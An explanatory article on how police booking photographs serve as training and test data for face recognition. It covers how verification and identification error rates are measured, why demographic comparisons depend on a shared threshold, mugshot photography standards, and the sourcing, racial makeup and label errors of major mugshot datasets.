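# Booking photographs as training and test data for face recognition, and their demographic error rates

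## How face recognition works and how its errors are counted

A booking photograph, or mugshot, is the standardised photograph that police take of a person they have arrested. In the United Kingdom it is usually called a custody image. Police collections contain millions of these photographs, often with several of the same person taken years apart, and fingerprints confirm each person's identity. Few other collections of faces have all of these features, so booking photographs have become very useful for face recognition, the automatic comparison of faces to establish identity.

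Booking photographs have three uses in face recognition. Developers can use them as training data, from which a neural network learns to describe faces. Testers use them as test data to measure how often a finished algorithm makes errors. Police search a database of them when they have a picture of an unknown suspect. A complaint that mugshots bias face recognition could concern any of these uses, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

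Training photographs shape the algorithm, so they affect everyone it later processes. Test photographs don't change the algorithm, but bad ones distort the measurement of its errors. If a test set holds photographs of two different people under one name, an algorithm that correctly gives the pair a low score is counted as missing a match. This has happened on a large scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests of face recognition, under the name FRVT until 2023 and FRTE since. When NIST (2019) replaced the mugshot set it had used for the previous two years with one that had more reliable identity labels, the measured rate of missed matches fell substantially, even though the algorithms had not improved. The search database determines who can be returned as a false match, since a search can only return people whose photographs are in it.

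Much of the published evidence concerns booking photographs as test data. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) studied demographic effects in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* by running algorithms on mugshots and other government photographs. They ran the algorithms exactly as the developers had submitted them and trained none of them on those photographs. Such a test measures an algorithm's errors on mugshots but does not show how training on mugshots would affect the algorithm.

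### From two photographs to a decision

Face recognition works by comparing pairs of images. Verification (1:1) tests whether two images show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. Identification (1:N) compares one image, the probe, with a database of N people, the gallery.

To compare two images, software first detects the face in each, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and other landmarks sit in standard positions. A neural network converts each aligned face into a template (also called a feature vector or embedding), a list of numbers that encodes identity. Another component compares the two templates and produces a similarity score. The system declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, stresses that the system's owner chooses this threshold to put a policy into effect, and that the algorithm does not fix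 it.

ArcFace is an openly available algorithm that researchers often use. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2023) describes how it turns a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into a template of 512 numbers and scores two templates by their cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between the templates, treated as directions in a 512-dimensional space. It is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if they are unrelated.

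Different algorithms use different scales, so a raw score can't be interpreted without knowing which algorithm produced it. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scores the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scores it at 0.4118. Both scores are strong matches, at levels that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gives the pair a higher score than Paravision's, 0.562, but does not match them.

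The template network is trained on many photographs of many people, each labelled with the identity of the person shown. Commonly, the network has a final layer with one output for every person in the training set. For each photograph, the network computes the probability that it shows each of these people, and its weights are adjusted to raise the probability of the right one. After many repetitions, the next-to-last layer produces numbers that are similar across photographs of one person and differ between people, because otherwise the final layer could not tell them apart. The developer then discards the final layer and keeps the rest. The VGGFace2 model that Pangelinan and colleagues also describe works this way, with a template of 2,048 numbers from the next-to-last layer.

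The trained network has no built-in representation of any particular person. Grother and colleagues point out that, in use, it mostly processes faces that were not in its training set. But the training set still determined which differences between faces the network had to learn. If it contained few faces from a group, the network may be worse at telling members of that group apart. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page gives this as one possible source of unequal errors.

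Some failures begin before any comparison is made. Grother and colleagues mention a camera whose narrow view cuts off the top of a tall person's head, which may cause a rejection at almost any later stage. In their tests, if an algorithm cannot produce a template from an image, any verification involving that image gets a score of zero, which raises the count of missed matches and slightly lowers the count of false matches.

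### The four error rates

Two images of the same person form a genuine pair, and two images of different people an impostor pair (no one need be pretending anything). Verification has one error rate for each kind, both of which depend on the threshold T:

- **False non-match rate:** FNMR(T) = genuine pairs scoring below T ÷ all genuine pairs
- **False match rate:** FMR(T) = impostor pairs scoring T or above ÷ all impostor pairs

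Identification needs its own pair of rates, because the unit is now a whole search:

- **False positive identification rate:** FPIR(N, T) = searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate scoring T or above ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery
- **False negative identification rate:** FNIR(N, R, T) = searches for people in the gallery whose true match lies outside the top R candidates or scores below T ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

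Raising the threshold lowers FMR and FPIR but raises FNMR and FNIR. Because of this trade-off, a single "accuracy" figure for an algorithm is almost meaningless. Grother and colleagues also prefer counting misses to counting hits, because a fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% doubles the number of misses, even though it looks trivial.

The last formula includes R because many investigators set the threshold to zero and have the system return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for a person to look through. Every search for someone outside the gallery then returns candidates, so FPIR is always 100%. The useful measure of the algorithm in that mode is FNIR(N, R, 0), the share of searches in which the right person is missing from the list.

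Operators of access control systems typically aim for a false match rate (FMR) between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and measuring rates this low takes a great many comparisons. With M impostor comparisons, a tester cannot reliably measure an FMR below roughly 3/M. A thousand people with one photograph each yield 499,500 impostor pairs, so the lowest measurable FMR is about six in a million, and somewhat higher in practice because the pairs reuse the same images. Large police collections appeal to testers partly because they provide so many pairs.

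The FMR also depends on how the tester forms impostor pairs. Random pairing often matches people whom an algorithm is unlikely to confuse, such as an old man and a young woman. Using portraits from immigration applications, Grother and colleagues found that pairing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth raised the FMR more than tenfold over random pairing. Two published FMRs are therefore comparable only if the testers formed the pairs in the same way.

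### One threshold, two groups

A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate, at the same threshold, between groups defined by, for instance, race, sex or age. The same-threshold condition is missing from much of the literature.

In an invented example, an algorithm compares photographs of people from two groups. In group A, impostor scores average 0.00 and genuine scores average 0.60. In group B, both averages are 0.05 higher. Each of the four sets of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The operator sets the same threshold, 0.40, for everybody.

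| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| FMR at the shared threshold of 0.40 | 32 in a million | 233 in a million |
| FNMR at the shared threshold of 0.40 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Threshold that gives an FMR of 32 in a million | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| FNMR at that group's own threshold | 2.3% | 2.3% |

At the shared threshold, two different people from group B are about seven times as likely to match falsely as two from group A. Group B also has far fewer missed matches. The same small shift in scores causes both effects.

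Suppose a researcher instead compares the groups at equal FMR, a common way to report results. Fixing the FMR at 32 in a million implicitly gives group B its own threshold, 0.45. The FNMR is then 2.3% for both groups, and the researcher reports no difference. The same would happen at any other FMR, so the two groups' curves of FNMR against FMR are identical.

That comparison correctly measures how well the algorithm could separate people within each group if an operator set a separate threshold for each group. But according to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to all comparisons, whatever the camera, the surroundings or the person's demographic group. Under that practice, people in group B would experience the sevenfold difference.

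Real data have a similar shape. Pangelinan and colleagues, summarising earlier comparisons of African American and white subjects, describe a general consensus that at a fixed threshold the former have more false matches and the latter more missed ones. They leave out studies based only on error tradeoff curves, because those can hide the fact that groups reach the same FMR at different thresholds. Grother and colleagues discount one such study by name. El Khiyari and a co-author had used MORPH, a research dataset of booking photographs, and reported better verification results for men, older people and white people. They gave FNMR at a fixed FMR, which buried any difference in false matches. (Their algorithms were also poor: the best missed 6% of genuine pairs while falsely matching 1% of impostor pairs.)

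NIST fixes one threshold per algorithm and then counts errors separately for each group. For its current table of false match differentials, it chooses the threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or three in 100,000. The rates for individual groups can be well above or below that figure, and the table is meant to show this spread.

### From one comparison to a million

A threshold that is strict enough for unlocking a door may be hopeless for searching a database. Many search algorithms simply compare the probe with every person in the gallery and sort the results, so each search is N chances for a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the arithmetic. A search for someone who is not in the gallery avoids a false positive only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold, hence

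FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When FMR is much smaller than 1/N, this is very nearly N × FMR. Turned round, it gives the FMR that a search system needs:

FMR = FPIR / N

Grother and colleagues give the example of a gallery of one million people whose operator will accept a false positive in one search out of a hundred, an FPIR of 0.01. The FMR must then be 0.01 / 1,000,000, or one in 100 million. That is a thousand times stricter than the strictest FMR usually used for access control, one in 100,000. At that rate, the same gallery would produce an average of ten false matches per search, and practically every search would return a false positive.

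Differences between groups carry over. Take the invented algorithm again, at its threshold of 0.40, with a gallery of 1,000 people who all belong to the searched person's own group. A search for an absent member of group A returns a false positive 3.1% of the time, and for group B the figure is 20.8%. (The shortcut N × FMR would give 3.2% and 23.3%, so it is already drifting for group B.)

Real galleries are mixed, and NIST extends the approximation to cover them. For a person in group i,

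FPIR_i ≈ n₁ × FMR_i1 + n₂ × FMR_i2 + …

where n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery and FMR_i1 is the false match rate between groups i and 1. The risk to a searched person thus depends on who else is in the database as well as on the algorithm. A group's total number of false positives depends in addition on how often its members are searched for.

These formulas do not fit the significant minority of search algorithms that do something other than N independent comparisons. Some of these algorithms adjust the high end of the impostor scores so that FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows, which also reduces the variation between groups. For such algorithms, the only way to find the demographic differentials is to run searches and count the errors.

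### Gender classification is a different task

The best-known number in this area comes from a test of gender classification, which is a different task from face recognition. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. One product had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Pangelinan and colleagues note that press coverage generally failed to separate the two tasks, with headlines such as "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

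A gender classifier assigns one image to a category chosen by its developers, whereas a recognition algorithm measures how alike two images are. The test that produced the 34.7% error rate had no genuine or impostor pairs and no match threshold, so the figure is neither an FMR nor an FNMR. The scales also differ, because guessing at random between two labels gives an error rate of 50%, while a recognition system with a false match rate of even 1% would be useless for most purposes. NIST now tests the two kinds of software in separate programmes, FRTE for recognition and FATE for analysis tasks such as estimating age.

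None of this makes the 2018 result wrong or irrelevant. Grother and colleagues call it a cautionary tale because it showed that demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that some developers' products handle this much better than others. Finding out whether recognition algorithms have a comparable problem, and how large it is, required a separate test using pairs of photographs.

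## How a booking photograph is taken and what the standard controls

Many of the photographs in face recognition tests are booking photographs, whose format is much older than the software. In the 1880s Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk at the Paris police prefecture, began recording the body measurements of arrested people so that police could recognise repeat offenders who gave false names. He added front and profile portraits, taken at a fixed scale. Police forces in many countries copied the two views, and many still use them.

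The modern American rules date from the 1990s. According to Grother and colleagues, the FBI asked NIST to recommend good practice for state and local police because digital cameras were about to replace the film cameras that police had used for almost a century. The rules in NIST's *Best Practice Recommendation for the Capture of Mugshots* (1997) came from a workshop in October 1995. They were meant for human examiners. The frontal view, for instance, became compulsory because it was the one most commonly used in photo line-ups. The FBI did not deploy automated face recognition until more than a decade later. But the same rules also suit algorithms, because both people and algorithms compare faces more easily when little besides the person can differ between two photographs.

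### What each rule removes

**Pose.** The subject looks straight at the camera. For its more detailed grades of mugshot, NIST later required the head to be less than five degrees off straight in the frontal view. Software can correct a head tilted towards one shoulder by rotating the picture, but rotation can't recover the part of the cheek that is hidden when the head turns sideways. In a 2026 talk, Grother showed that missed matches and false matches both rise as the head turns.

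The 1997 rules don't specify camera distance or lens, but the later ones call for a distance of typically 1.5 to 2.5 metres and a lens of 90 to 130 mm on a 35 mm camera. Distance matters because perspective changes the proportions of a face in a photograph. If a person's ears are 12 cm further from the camera than the tip of the nose, the nose appears about 6% too large relative to the ears at two metres, and 30% too large at 40 cm, roughly the distance of a selfie. Resizing the photograph can't correct this, so an algorithm comparing the two photographs has to match two differently shaped faces.

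NIST asked for at least three balanced lights, diffused to minimise shadows and to avoid bright spots on the cheeks and forehead. The later rules also prohibit a single bare flash and dark shadows in the eye sockets. Even lighting removes shadows that would move with the lamp, such as the one beside the nose, and bright spots that would hide skin detail.

The wall behind the subject is plain, smooth and grey, and reflects 18% of the light. This keeps clutter out of the picture and makes the outline of the head easy to find. The wall is also used to check exposure.

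The later rules call for a neutral expression, with the eyes open and the mouth closed. A smile moves the cheeks and the corners of the mouth, which can look like a difference in face shape. In 1997 NIST wanted glasses removed because of glare, but the later rules specify that they stay on and that a second photograph be taken without them if the glare is bad. The same person may therefore appear with or without glasses, depending on which rules a police department follows.

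**Framing, focus and resolution.** The eyes sit about 55% of the way up the image, the head fills half its width, and everything from the nose to the ears is in focus. Exact placement matters little to recognition software, because it crops and rescales the face. It helps more that the whole head is sure to be in the frame, sharp, and made up of enough pixels. At the minimum image size of 480 by 600 pixels, the head is about 240 pixels wide, roughly twice the width of the image that ArcFace uses.

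### Grades of mugshot

American agencies exchange face images, fingerprints and other biometric records in a format called ANSI/NIST-ITL. The format grades face images by a number called the subject acquisition profile (SAP). In the proposal that added this number, NIST gave level 20 to "legacy" mugshots, level 30 to mugshots that follow the 1997 recommendation, and level 40 to an enhanced version. Levels 50 and 51 are far more detailed.

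| SAP level | Minimum image size (pixels) | Share of image width filled by the head | Resulting head width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 480 × 600 | 50% | 240 |
| 40 | 768 × 1,024 | 50% | 384 |
| 50 | 3,300 × 4,400 | 50% | 1,650 |
| 51 | 2,400 × 3,200 | 70% | 1,680 |

A record at level 50 or 51 also needs at least five photographs: one from the front, two profiles and two half profiles. Most of this extra detail is for human examiners, who have long specified much higher resolution than automated systems use, as Grother and colleagues note. An algorithm could in principle use it too, since skin texture can distinguish identical twins, whom ordinary face recognition confuses. But deployed systems very often run on images of 480 by 640 pixels or less, which are often too coarse to show skin texture.

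A later NIST rule limits compression of the facial area to a ratio of 15 to 1, a figure derived from studies of how well algorithms matched faces at high and low resolution.

Stathakis, Fiumara and colleagues (2026) prepared the current edition of the standard, *Data Format for the Interchange of Fingerprint, Facial and Other Biometric Information*. *NIST updates biometric data exchange format standard*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, says the revision mostly concerns machine-readable records, added metadata and clearer wording. The photographic rules may still change because NIST has planned a working group on images for automated face recognition that would re-examine the mandatory fields for level 30 and above.

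### Exposure for dark and light skin

NIST explicitly considered both dark and light skin when it wrote the rules. Grother and colleagues explain that a photograph can easily have dark or bright areas large enough to hide the features of the face.

The main safeguard is the grey wall, which the photographer checks at several patches in the digital image. Red, green and blue each have a value from 0 to 255. In every patch, each colour must average between 105 and 125, and no two averages may differ by more than 10. The first condition controls exposure, and the second limits any colour cast. If every booking room met both conditions under similar lights, a person's face would appear about equally bright at every arrest.

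Cameras that adjust brightness automatically can push the grey background outside the permitted range. In *Gray Calibration of Digital Cameras to Meet NIST Mugshot Best Practice*, Rubinfeld and Wilson (1999) photographed two people in light and black shirts against a grey wall. On the first camera, the empty wall had a grey level of 118. It rose to 122 or 126 behind a light shirt and to 133 or 134, outside the permitted range, behind a black shirt. On a second camera, it rose from 113 for the empty wall to 129 or 136 behind a black shirt. The cameras were compensating for dark clothing by brightening the whole picture, including the face, so a change of shirt between two arrests could change how bright someone's face appears.

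Rubinfeld and Wilson recommended cameras with manual controls, so that the background stays constant. They also recommended adjusting the exposure for each subject's clothing, skin and hair. These recommendations conflict, because a constant background requires the same exposure for everyone, but showing the most detail in a very dark or very pale face requires changing it.

The 1997 rules require a check of the wall only. For levels 40 and above, NIST added a check of the face, requiring visible gradations of texture in every patch of skin. Since 2004, ISO/IEC 19794-5, an international standard for portrait photographs, has required at least seven bits of content in each colour channel, or 128 distinct levels of brightness. But in 2019 Grother and colleagues observed that many agencies still used cameras that neither detect the face nor set the exposure by it.

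Measurements on booking photographs suggest that the standard grey background is not enough to make facial brightness consistent across demographic groups. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) studied MORPH, whose photographs have this background and consistent indoor lighting. They measured the average brightness of facial skin on a scale of 0 to 255, leaving out the eyes, the nose and any area where a beard might grow. The average was 139 for African American men, 144 for African American women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women.

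Wu and colleagues called the darkest 15% of all the images under-exposed and the brightest 15% over-exposed. African American faces were more likely to be labelled under-exposed, and white faces over-exposed. A correct photograph of dark skin is darker than a correct photograph of light skin, so these labels don't prove that the photographers made mistakes. But they do show that a standard set-up can leave one group's faces much closer to the dark end of the scale, where detail is easier to lose. They advise adjusting the lighting for each person. The effect on recognition is a separate question, and leading algorithms can often match two photographs even when both are moderately under-exposed or over-exposed.

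### What the rules leave uncontrolled

The 1997 document was only a recommendation, and NIST did not intend it to make existing collections unacceptable. Photographs in police files often do not fully meet the standard. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) describes the main mugshot set used in its tests, which comes from routine American bookings between 2002 and 2017. These images comply reasonably well with SAP levels 10 to 20, which are below the level assigned to the 1997 recommendation. The most common departure is a head turned or tilted slightly away from the frontal position.

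The photographs are also heavily compressed. Many of the files measure 480 by 600 pixels and take up 18 to 36 kilobytes, which is about 0.5 to 1 bit per pixel, although NIST gives only the lower figure. An uncompressed colour image has 24 bits per pixel, so the later compression limit of 15 to 1 would leave 1.6 for the face, well above the rate in these files. JPEG compression tends to discard the finest detail first, and little skin texture can survive at such low rates.

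Even this set is cleaner than what booking rooms produce, because NIST removed images that did not show a face and set aside webcam and profile photographs for separate tests. The webcam images have uneven lighting, low contrast, cropped heads and other faults. The mugshot error rates in NIST's main tests therefore come from the better photographs in the collection.

A photographic standard cannot control how a person's appearance changes between arrests. People age, gain or lose weight, grow beards and change their hair, and some arrive at booking with a fresh injury. The only rule about hair, which applies to the higher SAP levels, is to push it back from the ears. Grother lists long-term ageing and injury among the remaining causes of error in 2026, along with children's faces and very poor images. Ageing can also distort comparisons between groups, because a group whose photographs were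 taken further apart in time may have more missed matches for that reason alone.

### Why developers and testers like these photographs

Booking photographs are attractive first because they include repeated photographs of the same people, which allow large studies of ageing. For one such test, NIST enrolled the oldest photograph of each of about 3.1 million people and searched with almost 11 million others. Researchers could not recruit volunteers on that scale, and two laboratory studies of demographic effects that Grother and colleagues review had only 363 and 525 participants.

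A second attraction of booking photographs is that police take prints of all ten fingers at booking, which link a person's arrests without relying on the face or the name given. Some searches of the mugshot gallery returned high scores for supposedly different people. Because of the fingerprint links, Grother and colleagues could largely discount mislabelling and point to twins and other siblings. The labels are still not perfect, and in 2026 Grother again named people enrolled under two identities as one cause of such scores, in a gallery of 12 million.

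The photographs also differ in few ways unrelated to identity. NIST (2022) lists properties that influence accuracy, including illumination, exposure, focus, resolution, head angle, expression and sunglasses. The booking rules cover nearly all of these. If two groups then have different error rates, bad photography is a less likely explanation than it would be for snapshots. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers also cannot know whether someone has brightened or otherwise edited images collected from the web.

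The collections are large enough to allow still tighter control. To compare black and white men, Grother and colleagues built a gallery with 800,000 of each, all aged 20 to 40. They searched it with photographs taken in a later calendar year than the enrolled photograph, but no more than five years after it.

Developers like these collections for much the same reasons, since repeated bookings supply the labelled photographs that training requires.

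### The cost of uniformity

Booking photographs are convenient because they leave out most of the variation found in other face images. Grother (2021), in *NIST Quality Evaluations*, arranged types of face image by how far the photographer controls the scene and the subject cooperates. Mugshots and passport-style portraits are the most controlled, selfies are less controlled, and public video and covert photographs are far less controlled still. A surveillance camera may look down on someone who is moving, badly lit and unaware of the camera. A collection of booking photographs contains almost no images like that, so it cannot be used to train an algorithm to handle them or to measure how often it fails on them. Mahlmeister (2025), in *ISO/IEC 25447 Less constrained face capture*, described a draft standard for less controlled conditions, with publication expected at the end of 2026.

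Grother and colleagues address the objection that tests on such tidy images "don't translate to everyday scenarios". They reply that they found demographic differences even in high-quality photographs, especially in false matches, and that agencies such as the FBI had worked to ensure that the photographs in their own systems were good. The first point is strong because poor photography can't fully explain a difference that appears in good photographs. But we can't infer from it how large the difference would be in bad ones, and for missed matches even the ranking of the groups by error rate changed when the image quality fell.

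Good algorithms can now recognize faces in photographs that depart far from the standard. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search the gallery with other photographs of himself. The algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, for photographs that included a full profile and one with his face in shadow. Searches with some other photographs failed, and the test covered only his face.

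In the same talk, Grother showed a face of only 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score when compared with a different person. A very small image can therefore cause a false match as well as a missed one, and a test limited to photographs of at least 480 by 600 pixels would not reveal this.

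## Who is in the booking-photograph datasets and how they are labelled

Who appears in a booking-photograph dataset depends on whom police arrest, how often they arrest them, and which of the photographs someone later puts into the dataset. Research on booking photographs relies mainly on five collections, which range from about 1,300 photographs to almost 27 million.

### Five collections

NIST Special Database 18 consists of old black-and-white prints that the FBI gave to NIST in the 1990s. It contains 3,248 images of 1,573 people, 95% of them men (Watson and Flanagan, 2016, *NIST Special Database 18 Mugshot Identification Database*). NIST distributes the set for developing and testing mugshot recognition, but it is too small for most modern work. Only 131 people have more than one frontal photograph. The files record sex and age but not race.

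Jon Keegan, a journalist who obtained a copy of NIST's Special Database 18, found that 175 of the people in it were minors when police photographed them, including two 12-year-olds. According to his account, *Special Database 18* (Beautiful Public Data, 2023), NIST responded by pausing distribution and telling everyone who had the dataset to delete the minors' photographs. By April 2025 NIST was offering the dataset again through a request site. The advertised totals were still 3,248 images and 1,573 people, so it is unclear whether NIST has removed the minors' photographs.

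NIST Special Database 32, also called the Multiple Encounter Dataset, contains photographs of people who have since died. In December 2008 the FBI supplied their records to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government (Watson, *Multiple Encounter Dataset I (MEDS-I)*). *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset II (MEDS-II)* (Founds, Orlans and colleagues, 2011) describes the full set of 1,309 images of 518 people. The dataset was meant to help the FBI and its partners improve their face recognition tools and train their staff. NIST was still distributing it in June 2026.

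MORPH comes from public records. *MORPH Database* (Albert and Ricanek, 2008) presents it as a way to study how ageing affects face recognition, which requires photographs of the same adults at different ages. The name covers several releases. The 2008 non-commercial release has 55,134 mugshots of 13,617 people, taken between 2003 and 2007. The version that Wu and colleagues used for their brightness measurements has 127,319 images. *MORPH-II* (Bingham, Yip and colleagues, 2017) estimates that more than 500 publications had cited the dataset by then.

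The University of North Carolina Wilmington (UNCW) sells MORPH. In July 2025, UNCW's *MORPH* page offered the 55,134-image set to verified academic researchers. By December 2026, UNCW listed two larger releases, MORPH 4 and MORPH 5, but no academic set. New research groups may therefore have trouble getting the photographs to repeat the older studies.

Another large collection comes from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida. In *Face Recognition Performance*, Klare, Burge and colleagues drew on more than a million of its mugshots, obtained under Florida's "Sunshine" public records laws. They used 102,942 of them, two for each person, to compare groups defined by race, sex and age. They note that some of the people may never have been convicted and should be presumed innocent. Such access depends on state law. By Keegan's count, 31 states treat mugshots as public to some degree,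 but New York has recently exempted them from public records requests.

FRVT 2018, the main mugshot set in NIST's tests, is far larger than the others, with 26,986,919 photographs of 12,331,255 people. Craig Watson of NIST said the mugshots came from the FBI in an interview with Scientific American, *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*. They went through human-subjects, legal and privacy reviews before NIST received them. NIST does not share them, and it runs the developers' software on its own computers.

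| Collection | Photographs | People | Source | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Database 18 | 3,248 | 1,573 | FBI, scanned prints | Yes, on request from NIST |
| Special Database 32 | 1,309 | 518 | FBI, people who have died | Yes, on request from NIST |
| MORPH, 2008 release | 55,134 | 13,617 | Public records, 2003–2007 | No longer listed |
| MORPH 5 | over 521,000 | over 106,000 | Sold by UNCW | Yes, for a fee |
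| Pinellas County | over 1 million | not stated | Sheriff's office | By public records request, if at all |
| FRVT 2018 | 26,986,919 | 12,331,255 | FBI, bookings 2002–2017 | No |

### Arrests and repeat arrests

In the FRVT 2018 set, 60.2% of the photographs are labelled white, 33.3% Black, 1.1% Asian and 0.7% American Indian, and 75.5% show men. Police photographed some people more often than others, so the shares are different when counted by person. Men are 71.3% of the people in the set, and Black people are 27.3%.

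The next table compares this set with Wu and colleagues' version of MORPH. NIST publishes each group's share of people and the average number of photographs per person, from which the group's share of photographs can be calculated.

| Group | FRVT 2018: people | Photographs each | Share of photographs | MORPH: people | Photographs each | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 19.9% | 2.93 | 26.6% | 33.5% | 6.4 | 44.2% |
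| Black women | 7.4% | 1.99 | 6.7% | 22.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| White men | 48.4% | 2.10 | 46.4% | 33.5% | 4.0 | 27.7% |
| White women | 16.5% | 1.85 | 13.9% | 10.6% | 3.9 | 8.6% |

(The remaining people in FRVT 2018 are Asian, American Indian or of unrecorded race or sex. This version of MORPH has only the four groups shown.)

Because of repeat arrests, the racial mix of the photographs in MORPH differs from that of the people. Wu and colleagues count 8,839 Black men and 8,835 white men, but 56,245 photographs of the Black men and 35,276 of the white men. Overall, African Americans are about 56% of the people and 64% of the photographs. In the 2008 release, Black people are in 77% of the photographs, so two studies that use MORPH can have quite different samples.

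All these shares are well above the Black share of the US population. The researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont put that at 12.6% in 2019, compared with 47.5% of the photographs in Special Database 32, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. The Black share of FRVT 2018 is 2.2 times that 12.6% when counting people and 2.6 times when counting photographs. Most of the imbalance comes from who was booked at all, and repeat bookings add to it.

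A booking dataset is a sample of arrests, so a group's share of it depends on how many of its members live where the photographs come from, how likely police are to arrest them, and how often police rearrest them. EFF, an American digital rights group, attributes the over-representation of African Americans, Latinos and immigrants in mugshot databases to years of racially biased policing. Sarah Lageson, who studies criminal records at Rutgers University, told Keegan that mugshots are "basically just a reflection of who a police officer has decided to arrest". The datasets can't show how much of the imbalance is due to bias, because they don't record offences that did not lead to an arrest. But they don't represent the general population, or even the people who commit crimes.

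Dataset builders favour people whom police have arrested repeatedly, because studying ageing or missed matches requires at least two photographs of a person. In the 2008 release of MORPH, only 457 of the 13,617 people have a single photograph. If Black men elsewhere are also booked more often than white men, as they are in FRVT 2018, selecting for repeat arrests raises their share further.

Repeat arrests have an even larger effect when testers form genuine pairs, meaning two photographs of the same person. A person with n photographs supplies n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two photographs give one pair and ten give 45. Of the 518 people in Special Database 32, 14 have ten or more usable photographs, and they account for 896 of the 2,208 genuine pairs, or 41%. A missed-match rate from that set could therefore depend heavily on how well an algorithm does on those 14 people.

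Testers calculate each group's error rates separately, so an unbalanced test set does not by itself bias a comparison between groups, but it does limit which groups they can study. American Indians are only 0.6% of the people in FRVT 2018, but that is roughly 70,000 people. The 2008 release of MORPH has 13 photographs of Asian women, from six people, so studies using MORPH mostly compare Black and white people. Klare and colleagues had a million photographs to choose from but could not test Asian faces either, and they found only about 2,800 Hispanic people, compared with some 16,000 people in each of the Black and white groups.

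### What the race and sex labels mean

American police send booking records to the FBI in a standard format with five race codes. B is for people with origins in the Black racial groups of Africa, I is for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and U is for people whose race the police can't determine. The other two codes are very broad. Code A covers East Asians, Indians, Indonesians, Filipinos and Pacific Islanders. Code W covers "Caucasian" people and anyone of Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, Central or South American, or other Spanish origin, "regardless of race".

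Under these definitions, a Black Cuban man fits both B and W, and the code in his record depends on who filled in the form. About 0.1% of the photographs in FRVT 2018 have one of 17 race labels that are not in the standard. NIST left out about 762,000 of the 12.3 million people because they lacked a usable race and sex label.

It is also unclear who chooses the labels. NIST does not know whether people state their own sex at booking or the officer assigns it. Founds and colleagues report that the race and sex labels in Special Database 32 come either from observation or from the person photographed, and they describe race as ultimately a social or cultural interpretation. The local police told Bingham and colleagues that the people photographed supply most of the information in MORPH. Who chooses the label may matter little for most faces, but it could matter a lot for people of mixed ancestry.

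The word "white" means different things in different datasets. The Pinellas data and the 2008 release of MORPH both have a separate Hispanic category, so their white groups should contain fewer Hispanic people than NIST's. A ratio of Black to white error rates from either dataset is therefore not strictly comparable with one from FRVT 2018.

### How a mixed baseline changes a ratio

White people, especially white men, are often the baseline against which other groups are compared. Wu and colleagues, following NIST's practice, set their threshold at the score that gave white men a false match rate of one in 10,000, then applied it to all groups. If the baseline group is a mixture, its makeup affects both the threshold and the resulting ratios.

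In an invented example, two Black people match falsely in 50 out of a million comparisons, and two non-Hispanic white people in 10 out of a million. The ratio is 5. Now suppose that 30% of the people with the label white are Hispanic, and that a tester pairs people within that label at random. In 49% of the pairs neither person is Hispanic, in 42% one of them is, and in 9% both are. The measured rate is

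FMR(white) = 0.49 × FMR(neither) + 0.42 × FMR(one) + 0.09 × FMR(both)

The table keeps the threshold fixed and shows two possibilities. All rates are per million comparisons.

| | FMR, one Hispanic | FMR, both Hispanic | Measured white FMR | Ratio of Black to white FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Hispanic people in the white group | – | – | 10 | 5.0 |
| Hispanic people match falsely more often | 20 | 40 | 16.9 | 3.0 |
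| Mixed pairs rarely match | 2 | 10 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The algorithm performs identically on Black faces in all three rows, but the ratio ranges from 3.0 to 7.5. Adding a group with more false matches would raise the baseline and hide part of a difference. In the last row, Hispanic people have the same false match rate among themselves as other white people, but mixing the two groups creates many pairs of people who look less alike, which lowers the average. Random pairing lowered the false match rate in much the same way in Grother and colleagues' test on immigration portraits.

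Missed matches are simpler. Every genuine pair falls within one subgroup, so the combined rate is an average of the two subgroups' rates and lies between them. NIST gives no figure for the number of Hispanic people in FRVT 2018, so readers cannot work out from the published composition how far, or in which direction, the mixture shifts the dataset's ratios. The labels could partly explain a modest difference between the Black and white groups, but only a very unusual mixture could produce a tenfold one.

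### Label errors in MORPH

Researchers have checked MORPH more thoroughly than any of the other sets. Bingham and colleagues searched the 2008 release for people whose details changed from one arrest to the next. One person had conflicting sex labels, 33 had conflicting race labels, and 1,779, or 13% of everyone in the set, had more than one date of birth. These dates differed by as much as 32 years, and some people's recorded ages decreased between arrests.

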